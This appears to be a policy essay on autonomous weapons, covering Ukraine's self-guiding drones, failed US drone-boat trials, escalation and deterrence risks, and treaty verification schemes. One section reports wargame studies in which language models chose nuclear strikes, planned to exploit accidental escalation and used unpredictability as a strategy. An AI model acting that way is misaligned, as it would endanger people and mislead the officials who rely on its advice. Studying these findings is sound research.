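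Remote control can work on the ground. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, describes an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukrainian forces destroyed Russian positions without infantry, using dozens of ground vehicles and small drones, all remotely controlled.

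### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. In the usual remedy, described by Pavlov and Hunder (2025) in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, the pilot finds a target through the drone's camera, the software locks on to its image, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the link fails. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such drone that waits for target confirmation before locking on.

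This corresponds to the lock-on version of the loitering munition, which is semi-autonomous under the US directive. But the boundary is becoming less clear. One pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that he can set a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, and the software will adjust to the car.

CSIS gives the most widely useful estimate of how much self-guidance helps. Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance software, gave the Kyiv Independent preliminary results from one brigade. A Ukrainian official quoted by Reuters in 2024 described the hit rates of ordinary piloted drones and predicted what AI would achieve:

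| Basis of the figures | Without self-guidance | With self-guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS interviews with officials and manufacturers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| One brigade, according to the manufacturer | 20% | 80% |
| A Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |

The benefit of self-guidance depends heavily on how skilled the pilots already were. A hit rate of 80 per cent is eight times a new pilot's 10 per cent, but only 1.6 times a skilled unit's 50 per cent. CSIS reports that one or two self-guiding drones can do the work of eight or nine ordinary ones. If the ordinary drones need eight or nine launches per hit, their hit rate is about 12 per cent, close to a beginner's. A unit that already hits 40 per cent of the time needs an average of 2.5 drones per hit, and self-guidance at 80 per cent would halve that.

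Hit rates also depend on what counts as a hit. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces may expect a drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than strike a specific part of the target. To measure the software's effect, the same pilots would need to attack similar targets with it on and off. Without that comparison, the results may be skewed. Pilots may save the self-guiding drones for the most heavily jammed targets, which would understate the benefit, and a manufacturer has an incentive to cite its best brigade.

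Other accounts from 2025 are less enthusiastic. A Forbes analysis summarised by Euromaidan Press (2025) found that skilled human pilots were still better. The head of the manufacturer Vyriy Drone admitted that machine vision was developing more slowly than his company had expected. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both armies struggled with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which avoids jamming without requiring autonomy.

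German-made HX-2 drones had a poor start too. DW describes press reports in which Ukrainian soldiers said many could not fly or crashed soon after take-off during test deployments in 2025. The manufacturer, Helsing, is now supplying thousands, which the German government is paying for. Helsing may have fixed the faults, or the buyers may be willing to put up with them.

### The Hornet and how fast software changes

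By 2026 Ukraine was using self-guidance on a much larger scale. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, American-designed attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months before 2 September. Most of the strikes used AI guidance. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, puts the manufacturing cost of such drones in the thousands of dollars and reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes by them on Russian logistics vehicles in May. These figures can't be combined into a hit rate, because they cover different months and targets, and analysts can count only the strikes they know about.

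It is unclear whether the Hornet chooses its own targets. Janes describes a system for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, whereas RSIS writes that these drones home in "semi-autonomously". According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, the precise role of AI is very difficult to establish. If an operator picks each vehicle, the Hornet is a long-range version of the lock-on drones, but if it searches a road and picks a lorry itself, it is an autonomous weapon system and by far the best test yet of Dahm's worry.

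Ukrainian developers train small recognition models on small sets of images so that they can retrain them quickly. CSIS reports that the models need continuous updates as the enemy finds new ways to hide. "Continuous" could mean daily or monthly, and the interval limits how much anyone can learn about a particular version. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day, so an army would fly the 3,000 sorties of a demanding trial in 27 days. Software used for a month could build up that much evidence in combat, provided somebody recorded what each drone hit. If engineers replaced it after a week, it would have flown only about 770 sorties. If none failed, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 257.

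Self-guidance is easier to use for intercepting drones than for striking ground targets. In the New York Times, Varenikova (2026) reports dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones since November. An interceptor that misses wastes little, and it is easier to tell a civilian vehicle from a drone in the sky than from a radar vehicle under a net.

### Drone boats and other American trials

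In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as quoted in *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* on Law in Action, a blog hostile to Anduril. In a follow-up report, sailors complained that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

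Idling is a reasonable backup for one boat that receives a command it can't accept, but less so for a group, which can become a hazard to every other vessel in the exercise.

Two more accidents followed that summer. On 23 June a boat made by BlackSea Technologies accelerated while under tow, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* attributes this to "an inadvertent command" from a person. In July a boat made by Saronic stalled, and another BlackSea boat ran over it while officials were trying to fix the software. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and third-party autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely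 paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that third-party software and stands by its product.

Faults of this kind appear only when engineers put the parts together, so BlackSea's boat and L3Harris's software could both pass if each company tested its own product separately.

In November 2025, Reuters reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones had failed in Air Force tests that month. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* claims that Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 because Russian jamming kept cutting its communications, while Anduril says the drones struck a significant number of Russian targets. According to DroneXL (2025), Anduril blamed a malfunction of another drone, the Ghost X, on a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. A rotor fault is a reason to test a drone, but it isn't evidence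 of how well the drone makes decisions.

These trials partly served their purpose, since they exposed faults before a war and killed nobody. A navy that skipped them would probably have discovered the same faults only after it had a full fleet at sea. The trials are poor evidence that American systems are worse than other countries', because a government that controls its press can conceal a collision between two boats.

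### Has any state gained a lasting advantage?

The clearest naval success came from Ukraine's naval drones, which are mainly remote-controlled. Reuters reports that they cost about $250,000 each and have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The United States wants boats that move in swarms without human command and may cost a few million dollars each. For the price of one $3 million boat, a navy could buy 12 Ukrainian ones and lose most of them before one succeeded.

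Much of what Ukraine has achieved in the air is also due to the number of drones it uses. In 2024 it built nearly two million drones of all kinds and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. If all 10,000 had been used and had hit their targets 80 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the rest, they would have scored about 1 per cent of the hits. Breaking Defense reported an estimate that Ukraine aimed to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. By then Ukraine was producing 4.5 million small piloted drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

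Self-guidance probably gives Ukraine more hits under jamming, and it reduces the need for skilled pilots, which greatly helps an army that is short of people. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day. These gains are harder to attribute to skipping certification. Ukraine's wartime approval rules saved time, but because a person still picks the target, even the United States would require only ordinary testing for the same drone, not senior review.

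The Hornet fits the asymmetry claim better. An American company makes it, and Modern Ghana reports that the US Army frequently uses it in training. Ukraine has fired thousands of them in combat. Both countries have access to the technology, so Ukraine leads in using it because it is at war and accepts losses and mistakes that a peacetime army would not. If the Hornet does choose its own targets, Ukraine has gained experience that no trial could provide, but it would still be unclear how many of the vehicles the Hornet hit were the wrong ones.

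Any such lead looks unlikely to last. Pavlov and Hunder report that Russia also has drones that lock on to a target. A Ukrainian drone specialist quoted by The Strategist says Russia already makes extensive use of two models with onboard target recognition. CSIS thinks encryption will help Ukraine protect its software from copying, whereas an enemy can copy hardware within weeks. But Russia can write its own software and run it on parts that anyone can buy. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems came from companies based in the United States, and that most were ordinary commercial electronics.

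Ukraine's experience also can't show how much of an advantage a state would gain over a rival that waited for certification, because Russia has been sending new drones to the front too.

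## What does uncertified autonomy do to deterrence and crises?

In a crisis between states still at peace, a self-guiding drone's mistake might start a war. That could not have happened between Ukraine and Russia, which were already at war when they began using such drones. Autonomous weapons could also prevent a war. A state deters an attack by convincing its rival that attacking would bring more losses than gains, and a force that can keep fighting without its operators could add to those losses. Whether uncertified weapons make war more or less likely depends on how often they attack by mistake and on what the rival believes about them.

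### Mistakes at machine speed

If two navies each keep 50 armed autonomous boats in a disputed strait through a 30-day crisis, the boats spend a total of 3,000 boat-days there. If each boat has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of firing at the other side without cause, the chance of at least one such attack is about 26 per cent. At one in 100,000, it is 3 per cent. Even if one navy had earlier sent its 50 boats to sea for 60 days without a mistake, that record would rule out only a rate above one in 1,000. If the boats on both sides had a rate of one in 1,000, a mistaken attack during the crisis would be 95 per cent likely.

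Leaders need time to apologise for a mistake and pull their forces back. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) quotes Jürgen Altmann's 2004 warning that autonomous weapons on both sides "would create strong pressures for fast attack". A navy whose boats wait for a human decision may lose them before the decision arrives. Each side therefore has a reason to let its boats fire without human approval, and knows that the other side does too.

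*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which people played the governments and commanders in an invented conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. According to the study, machines are also likely to be worse than people at understanding the signals that rivals send each other, especially signals meant to reduce tension. A captain might recognise that a ship turning away with its radar off is backing down, while software that responds only to distance would keep firing until the ship was out of range.

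This can happen even when every boat meets its specification. Suppose one navy's boats follow any intruder at 500 metres. The other navy's boats point their targeting radar at anything that follows them that closely, and the first navy's boats treat targeting radar as the start of an attack and shoot. The ACAS X developers could find the conflict among three aircraft because they had the software for all of them. Each navy hides its software from the other, so it can certify its own boats only against a guess at how the other's will behave.

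Once shooting starts, the outcome depends on how strongly each side's software replies. If both sides answer with 1.2 times the force they receive, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the first attack. If each reply takes ten seconds, the exchange reaches that level in less than two minutes. If one side multiplies the force it receives by *a* and the other by *b*, the exchange grows when *ab* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. One side can therefore stop the growth alone. If it cuts its multiplier to 0.8 and the other stays at 1.2, the product is 0.96.

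Real battles are messier than this rule implies, but it may help explain the result of a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense reports that the experts who played it thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused them, or accepted them and then broke them. But the restrained side fares worse in each exchange, so its commanders will be tempted to drop the safety rules once they start losing boats.

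Stock exchanges have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges now pause trading in a share whose price moves too fast. Nobody has the authority to pause two navies, but each could program its own boats to stop after one exchange of fire and wait for an officer, and a simple monitor could enforce that limit.

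### The case that autonomy deters

An attacker who hopes to win quickly will try to jam the defender's radio links and destroy its headquarters. That would disable much of a remotely controlled force, but autonomous weapons could carry on. If a defender has 1,000 drones and self-guidance helps as much as CSIS's interviewees in Ukraine reported, an invader who jams the links must expect at least 700 hits instead of perhaps 200. But the Ukrainian pilots usually chose the targets, so a force that also had to find its own targets might do much worse.

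A defender whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait for one, which counters the pressure to fire first that Altmann described. Which effect is stronger probably depends on where the weapons are. A defender with munitions hidden in sheds along a coast doesn't need to fire first, but one whose boats spend every day within range of the rival's boats might. Sauer concludes that the strategic risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits, which is easier to accept for the boats than for the hidden munitions.

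RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A plausible reason is that a government would find it hard to ignore an attack that killed its sailors, but could accept the loss of an uncrewed boat. Yet RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. These two findings are hard to combine into advice, and both come from a single wargame.

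### What the rival believes

Weapons deter a rival only through what the rival thinks they will do. Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), another RAND study, says that deterrence will have to account for what AI can do, what others believe it can do, and the danger that states will use it before it is ready.

Suppose an invasion would bring the rival 40 units of gain, and the defender's munitions would inflict 100 units of loss if they worked. The rival should not invade if it thinks the munitions are more than 40 per cent likely to work. Munitions with a 60 per cent chance of working should therefore be enough to deter it, but if the rival puts the chance at 30 per cent, it will invade and both sides will suffer. A state could also deter with munitions that hardly work, as long as nobody finds out. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles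 show that such bluffs can succeed for a while but can also provoke the other side into building more weapons.

A certificate could persuade a rival that it has underrated a good weapon, provided the certifying authority is known to reject bad ones. But the certificate and the evidence behind it would also help the rival counter the weapon. A rival that learns the weapon is certified only for open desert can park its radars in towns, and one that learns from a test report which netting hides a vehicle knows what to buy. This is another reason to reveal how a weapon was tested but not how it performed, although the rival then has to take much of the claim on trust.

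Automation may also make a threat more believable, because a leader who threatens nuclear retaliation might lose her nerve, while a machine set to retaliate would not. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), using survey experiments on members of the public. Participants found automated nuclear threats more credible than threats that left the launch to people. The researchers also found downsides to making nuclear threats, particularly automated ones. In their second public study, which was a harder test, automated threats were not significantly more effective than the others at making people give in, so people may believe an automated threat without giving in to it.

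Members of the public may not react as a president would. Researchers also give survey respondents the facts about the threat, but a real rival would have to be persuaded that software it has never seen is switched on and works.

### Does unpredictability deter?

A state with poorly tested weapons might hope that their unpredictability will keep rivals away. Players in RAND's game did something related when they changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This resembles what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, in which one side raises the danger for everyone and hopes the other will back away first. With uncertified weapons, this tactic makes an accident more likely just when the two sides are closest to war. The rival also cannot see a software setting, so the signal works only if someone tells the rival about the change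 and is believed.

A threat also has to include a promise to leave the rival alone if it holds back. If a group of armed boats would fire on 90 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of ships passing peacefully, a rival is much safer keeping the peace. If poor software changes those figures to 60 and 30 per cent, attacking adds far less to the rival's risk.

Unpredictable weapons also make it harder to interpret an attack after it has happened. Imagine that a munition has just destroyed a radar station on the rival's coast. Before the attack, the rival saw a 1 per cent chance that the other state would order one that day. How it should read the attack depends on how often the munitions go wrong:

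| Chance of an accidental attack that day | Chance that the attack was ordered | What the rival will probably do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | Retaliate |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | Hard to say |
| 3 in 100 | 25% | Hold back, even if the attack was ordered |

When weapons are reliable, as in the top row, the rival will almost certainly think a rare accident was ordered. But accidents there happen only about once in 10,000 days. In the middle row an accident happens every 100 days, so a rival that retaliated only half the time would still retaliate for accidents about fifty times as often as in the top row.

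A reckless state might want to be in the bottom row, since it could order attacks and call them malfunctions. The rival could do the same if its own weapons were as bad, and then neither side's threats would deter much, and neither could use a warning shot to show that it was serious. The rival might also destroy the reckless state's weapons before they malfunction again.

### Human players and language models

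In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the wargame study's lead author, says she values games for the questions and unexpected insights they produce. Her own game produced both, and it gives a reason to worry about the speed of autonomous systems. But one game cannot show how often fast systems would cause escalation, or whether tested systems would cause less.

Lamparth and colleagues came closer to the problem of an unreliable weapon in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which the American side had a new autonomous weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crews' training. After a misfire caused Chinese casualties, the experts had to choose a response. Language models then played the same game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds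 and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated nuclear crises in which accidents could happen. Three language models played the leaders of rival powers across 21 two-player games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one and told only the model whose action it had changed. Like the state whose radar station was destroyed, the opponent saw the attack but didn't know whether it was intended.

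At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, but this rate reflects how Payne set the program and is not an estimate for real weapons. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident had escalated a lesser nuclear move. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen several battlefield nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Models that had an accident sometimes planned to exploit it, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

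Payne's games provide little evidence that unpredictability works as a strategy. Gemini 3 Flash did what it had announced only half the time, against 72 to 75 per cent for the other two models, and its reasoning presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns. It won four of its 12 games against the others, fewer than either of them, but 12 games are too few to separate the effect of unpredictability from the rest of its play. Nuclear threats and strikes also worked badly as deterrents for all three models, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 per cent of 268 such moves.

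### Models or rules?

One side or both used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that such results come largely from the games' rules. In their own games, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, even after one received new battlefield nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference mattered.

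Jensen and colleagues tested models with single questions instead of whole games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, with different real countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model. No model chose to use them in more than 1.9 per cent of responses.

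Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's comes from the length of his games, which averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision independently carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one player would use a nuclear weapon in about 45 per cent of games. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as differences in the models or scenarios, or opponents who hit back.

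The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. An official who consulted one of these models once would not know whether it would give the same advice again. For three models, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike made nuclear choices more common.

These studies are more relevant to AI advisers than to weapons, because a loitering munition does not write out its reasoning about credibility before it strikes. The results do bear on Johnson's argument that AI tools that replace human judgement in strategic decisions will be destabilising. A government might be taking advice from such a tool when one of its own munitions has just hit the wrong target.

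More runs would not make the simulations much better guides to a real crisis. League and Dawson point out that repeating a game with the same model measures the model's bias more precisely but does not remove it. When they ran games set in the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game, presumably because the model was repeating history. Human players are biased too, since a game encourages them to act and nobody dies if they choose badly. None of these games can be compared with a real nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, because there has never been one.

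### Should a state help its rival build safer weapons?

A state suffers from its rival's accidents as well as its own, so in the two-state game it could benefit from helping its rival with safety. The best-known precedent is the *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it is hard to say how much the American example influenced this.

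The United States lost little by sharing the idea of the lock, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful and the speech did not reveal how to defeat the American version. But a lock can still help a rival militarily, because a government that no longer fears theft or an unauthorised launch may keep more weapons ready and closer to the border.

That objection is stronger for autonomous weapons, since the same improvement often prevents accidents and wins battles. If help with testing raised the success rate of a rival's munitions from 60 to 85 per cent, they would hit 42 per cent more targets in a war. Suppose the help spared the giver 20 units of accidents a year but would add 200 units to its losses if war came. It would be worth giving only if the chance of war was below 10 per cent a year. States that are close to war have the most to fear from each other's accidents, yet they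 would have the least reason to help. Some methods avoid much of this problem:

| What the state shares | What it helps to prevent | How much it strengthens the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Designs for limits on area and flight time | Attacks across a border | Little |
| A rule that boats stop after one exchange of fire | Runaway escalation | Little, and it may weaken the rival in battle |
| Test pictures of buses and ambulances | Attacks on civilians | A little |
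| Methods for proving that software resists hackers | Hijacked weapons | A lot, because the giver's hackers are shut out too |
| Training pictures of military vehicles under netting | Attacks on the wrong vehicle | A lot |

A rival's distrust of its own weapons may also protect its neighbours. Chinese specialists expect soldiers to avoid systems they do not trust, so better tests could lead to more of those systems being used. Each boat in the strait would then make fewer mistakes, but there might be more boats. If the rival cut its error rate to a tenth of the current level and doubled its fleet, it would still make only a fifth as many mistakes. The case for helping the rival with testing is stronger still if it was going to field the boats anyway.

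The rival may not want the help. After 2001 the United States assisted Pakistan with nuclear security but reportedly did not hand over its locks, and Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. A navy would have the same worry about a rival's safety software, so it would find general methods that its own engineers can rebuild easier to accept than finished code. The state that shared the methods could not know, from the sharing alone, whether the other navy had implemented them.

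## Could states check limits on each other's autonomous weapons?

To find out whether the other navy had built the safety rules into its boats, a state would need treaty verification. How hard that is depends on what the two sides have promised:

| Promise | What a state would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None of its weapons can attack autonomously | What its weapons could do | New software can change this overnight |
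| A person orders every attack | What happened in each attack | The state that attacked holds the records |
| Its weapons have passed adequate tests | The results, and that the weapons in service match the ones tested | The results reveal strengths and weaknesses |

A state can keep one of these promises and break another. A navy whose officers order every attack meets a rule on human control, but it breaks a ban on weapons that can attack alone if its boats could do so. An army that tests such a munition for years still breaks the ban by owning it. Dahm worried about rivals who skip certification, so only the promise about testing addresses his claim directly, but the best-developed proposals deal with bans and human control.

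### One upload away

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn that making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. A state would need months to build more missiles after an inspection, but it could flip this switch as soon as the inspectors left. For this reason, Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a weapon could not attack by itself.

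Nuclear inspectors distinguished two identical-looking Soviet missiles by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI.

A state may find it harder to hide the development of an autonomous weapon than the switch that turns it on. Gubrud and Altmann expect militarily useful versions to need extensive trials under autonomous control, which would be difficult to conceal on a large scale. If they are right, a ban gives a state that means to cheat a reason to test less, because satellites are more likely to notice 3,000 test sorties than 30. That state would then know less about the faults of the weapons it used in a war.

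### What inspection gives away

A state that inspects a rival's code to check whether a weapon is autonomous may also learn how to defeat that weapon. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. An agreement needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage. No agreement can work if no level of inspection meets both conditions.

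Their model includes a condition for a state to keep its promise when the other side watches it only through spies and satellites. Leaving out the discount on future gains, it is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

In each period, the state can spend *k* on a secret attempt to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and the rival then learns of it at once. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability *τ*. Once the rival learns of an attempt, whether it succeeded or failed, the agreement ends and the state loses up to *S*, the most the agreement can offer it. *G* is how much better off the state would be if it got the new weapon than if the rival caught it first.

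Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 100, *G* is 400 and *k* is 5. The right-hand side is 35 and the left-hand side is 10 + 90*τ*, so the rival must have at least a 28 per cent chance of detecting each failed attempt. If spies and satellites cannot achieve that rate, the two sides need inspections, which must meet roughly the same condition.

Now suppose that each percentage point of detection gives the inspecting state information worth one unit in a war, and that the state would break the agreement to exploit information worth more than 20 units. Detection could then be no higher than 20 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating, so there is no workable agreement. If the information were worth half as much, any level between 28 and 40 per cent would work.

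Coe and Vaynman assume that arming usually takes many periods, which gives the rival time to respond. A software switch could work on the first night, which would make *λ* equal to 1. The left-hand side would then be 100 and the right-hand side 395, however good the inspections. The rival might not learn that the switch had worked. The agreement can hold only if *G* is small, which is most likely where autonomous weapons are little better than remotely controlled ones. Heavy jamming makes *G* larger because it disables remotely controlled weapons.

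Some historical cases support the argument. Coe and Vaynman report that the most successful naval limits between the world wars covered large warships, which spies could count. Iraq later obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow its government. Most Cold War agreements covered arms that each side could monitor for itself.

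The choice of equipment can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* recommends tools that collect only what the treaty requires and that both sides can examine. A fixed, low-resolution camera fits that description better than a human inspector, who can look around and cannot prove that she has forgotten what she saw.

### Limits that outsiders can see

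States could avoid having to inspect a weapon's software by limiting its physical features instead. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest limits on size, weight, endurance or payload. For example, states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

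Such a ban also covers remotely controlled weapons, which is a lot to ask of armies that rely on them. Altmann would prefer to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, since inspectors can see bomb bays and attachment points for weapons, but he accepts that too many countries already own armed drones. A state could also keep unarmed drones and store warheads elsewhere until it needed them.

Limits on the number of weapons require less information to check. In the earlier example of two navies in a strait, halving the number of boats would cut the chance of a mistaken attack during the crisis from 26 to 14 per cent. Each navy could count the other's boats without learning anything about their software.

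Lamberth and Scharre also suggest rules on behaviour, such as how autonomous vessels act near other ships. The other navy could see every day whether the boats kept their distance. But a software update could change that behaviour just before an attack. And if a rule required boats to stop after one exchange of fire, the other navy could see whether they obeyed it only once shooting had started.

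### Opening part of the weapon

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon that matter to the treaty. The owner would let them inspect the system that releases the weapon but could keep others, such as navigation, secret. Inspectors would assume that the secret parts contain AI and trace every instruction that reaches the release system. A small program called a checkpoint, placed between the secret parts and the release system, could let navigation send coordinates but block any order to fire.

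In a loitering munition, the checkpoint would have to be at the fuse, keeping the warhead inert until an operator's coded message arrived. The munition attacks by diving into its target, so its ordinary steering software could begin an attack without sending an order to fire. The HACMS researchers proved something similar for a helicopter, where software in the camera partition could not reach the flight controls. Formal verification could therefore support treaty verification, provided inspectors could confirm that the proof covered the code in the munition.

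Inspectors could store a *hash* of the open code to detect later changes. A hash is a short string computed from a file of any length. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis produce a hash of 64 characters. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. If inspectors hashed only the checkpoint, the army could retrain its recognition network every month without changing the hash.

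The owner could still install a reading device that always returns the expected hash, or add a wire that bypasses the checkpoint. Mittelsteadt suggests a sensor that learns the normal electromagnetic emissions of a weapon's computer and reports unfamiliar ones. A related method, developed with DARPA money, detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But worn circuits and nearby radar jammers can also alter the emissions, and the sensor would detect nothing from a munition switched off in a depot. An owner might also fear that the sensor could be used for spying, since emissions can reveal the code a computer is running.

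A cruder check is to open the weapon and look for specialised AI chips. Mittelsteadt warns that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones, so a small munition without a specialised chip could still be autonomous. Finding a chip would not prove autonomy either, because the munition may use it only to follow a target that its operator picked.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that present weapons may be too tightly interconnected to divide in this way. Lamberth and Scharre point out that constant monitoring also creates a new danger, because an innocent update just before a conflict could trigger an alert that a rival might take as proof of cheating.

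### Limiting computing power

Fujimoto and Benz suggest restricting the computing power that states use for military AI and monitoring it with tamper-resistant equipment. The restriction would not apply to civilian developers. The proposal depends on computing power being a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, which they offer as a hypothesis for others to test.

A limit on computing power looks doubtful for munitions, because it would have to be very low to stop small recognition models like Ukraine's. Lamberth and Scharre note that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one, and that the power needed for a given standard of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a network that needs 16 times the permitted amount would fit within the limit after three years. A state could also train its network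 in a civilian data centre and then give the army a copy.

Such limits might work better for the very large models that could plan whole campaigns. Even then, the drafters would have to exempt simulation used for testing. Otherwise, a state that ran a billion simulated sorties to find faults would use up its allowance sooner than a state that ran none.

### One attack, from command to inspection

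Instead of trying to establish what a weapon could do, Gubrud and Altmann would check what it did. Each state would register its remotely operated weapons and their control consoles with a treaty organisation. Each weapon and console would carry a *glass box*, a recorder whose hardware and software are open to everyone. Suppose one of the armed boats in the strait fires a missile under this scheme:

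| When | What happens | What the recorders keep | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The operator sees a hostile vessel, and her commander authorises an attack | The video on her screen, a view of her hands, and codes from both officers' keys | The navy |
| 14:02:40 | She selects the vessel and orders the boat to fire | Her commands | The navy |
| 14:02:40 | The console's glass box seals the record | A hash of the record and the time of the order | The console's glass box |
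| 14:02:42 | The boat launches its missile | The launch time and a hash of the boat's own data | The boat's glass box |
| 14:02:43 | The console sends its hash and time to the boat | A copy of both | The boat's glass box |
| Six weeks later | Inspectors visit the base | All the hashes and times | The treaty organisation |
| Nine months later | The organisation asks about this attack | The full record, which the navy now hands over | The navy and the organisation |

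The inspectors compute the hash of the record again. If the navy has changed even one frame of the video, the new hash will not match the one they collected. They check that the order came before the launch, and that the boat holds the console's hash, which shows that the two were in contact. Then they watch the video to judge whether the operator really chose the target. Until the navy hands over the record, the organisation has only meaningless strings and times, so anyone who stole its database would learn little.

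Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. The organisation could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those where a weapon reacted faster than a person could. If a navy made 1,000 attacks, 20 of them without human control, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20.

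A hash shows that nobody has altered a record since the glass box sealed it, but the navy could have staged the scene beforehand. It could order an officer to sit at the console and press the button whenever the software proposed a target, and every timestamp and hash would still be correct. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, so the inspectors would have to decide whether two seconds and a blurred image were enough for the officer to do that.

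A navy could also use an unregistered boat with no glass box. To detect this, the organisation would need other evidence of the attack.

Jamming can leave even an honest state unable to show that a human chose the target. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station beforehand. If the enemy is jamming the link, the data will not arrive, and the record will have the same gap as one from a munition that chose its own target. The control station would still have the operator's order if the operator had locked on to the target before losing contact. A treaty could close the gap by forbidding attacks without a working link, but anyone with a jammer could then prevent attacks.

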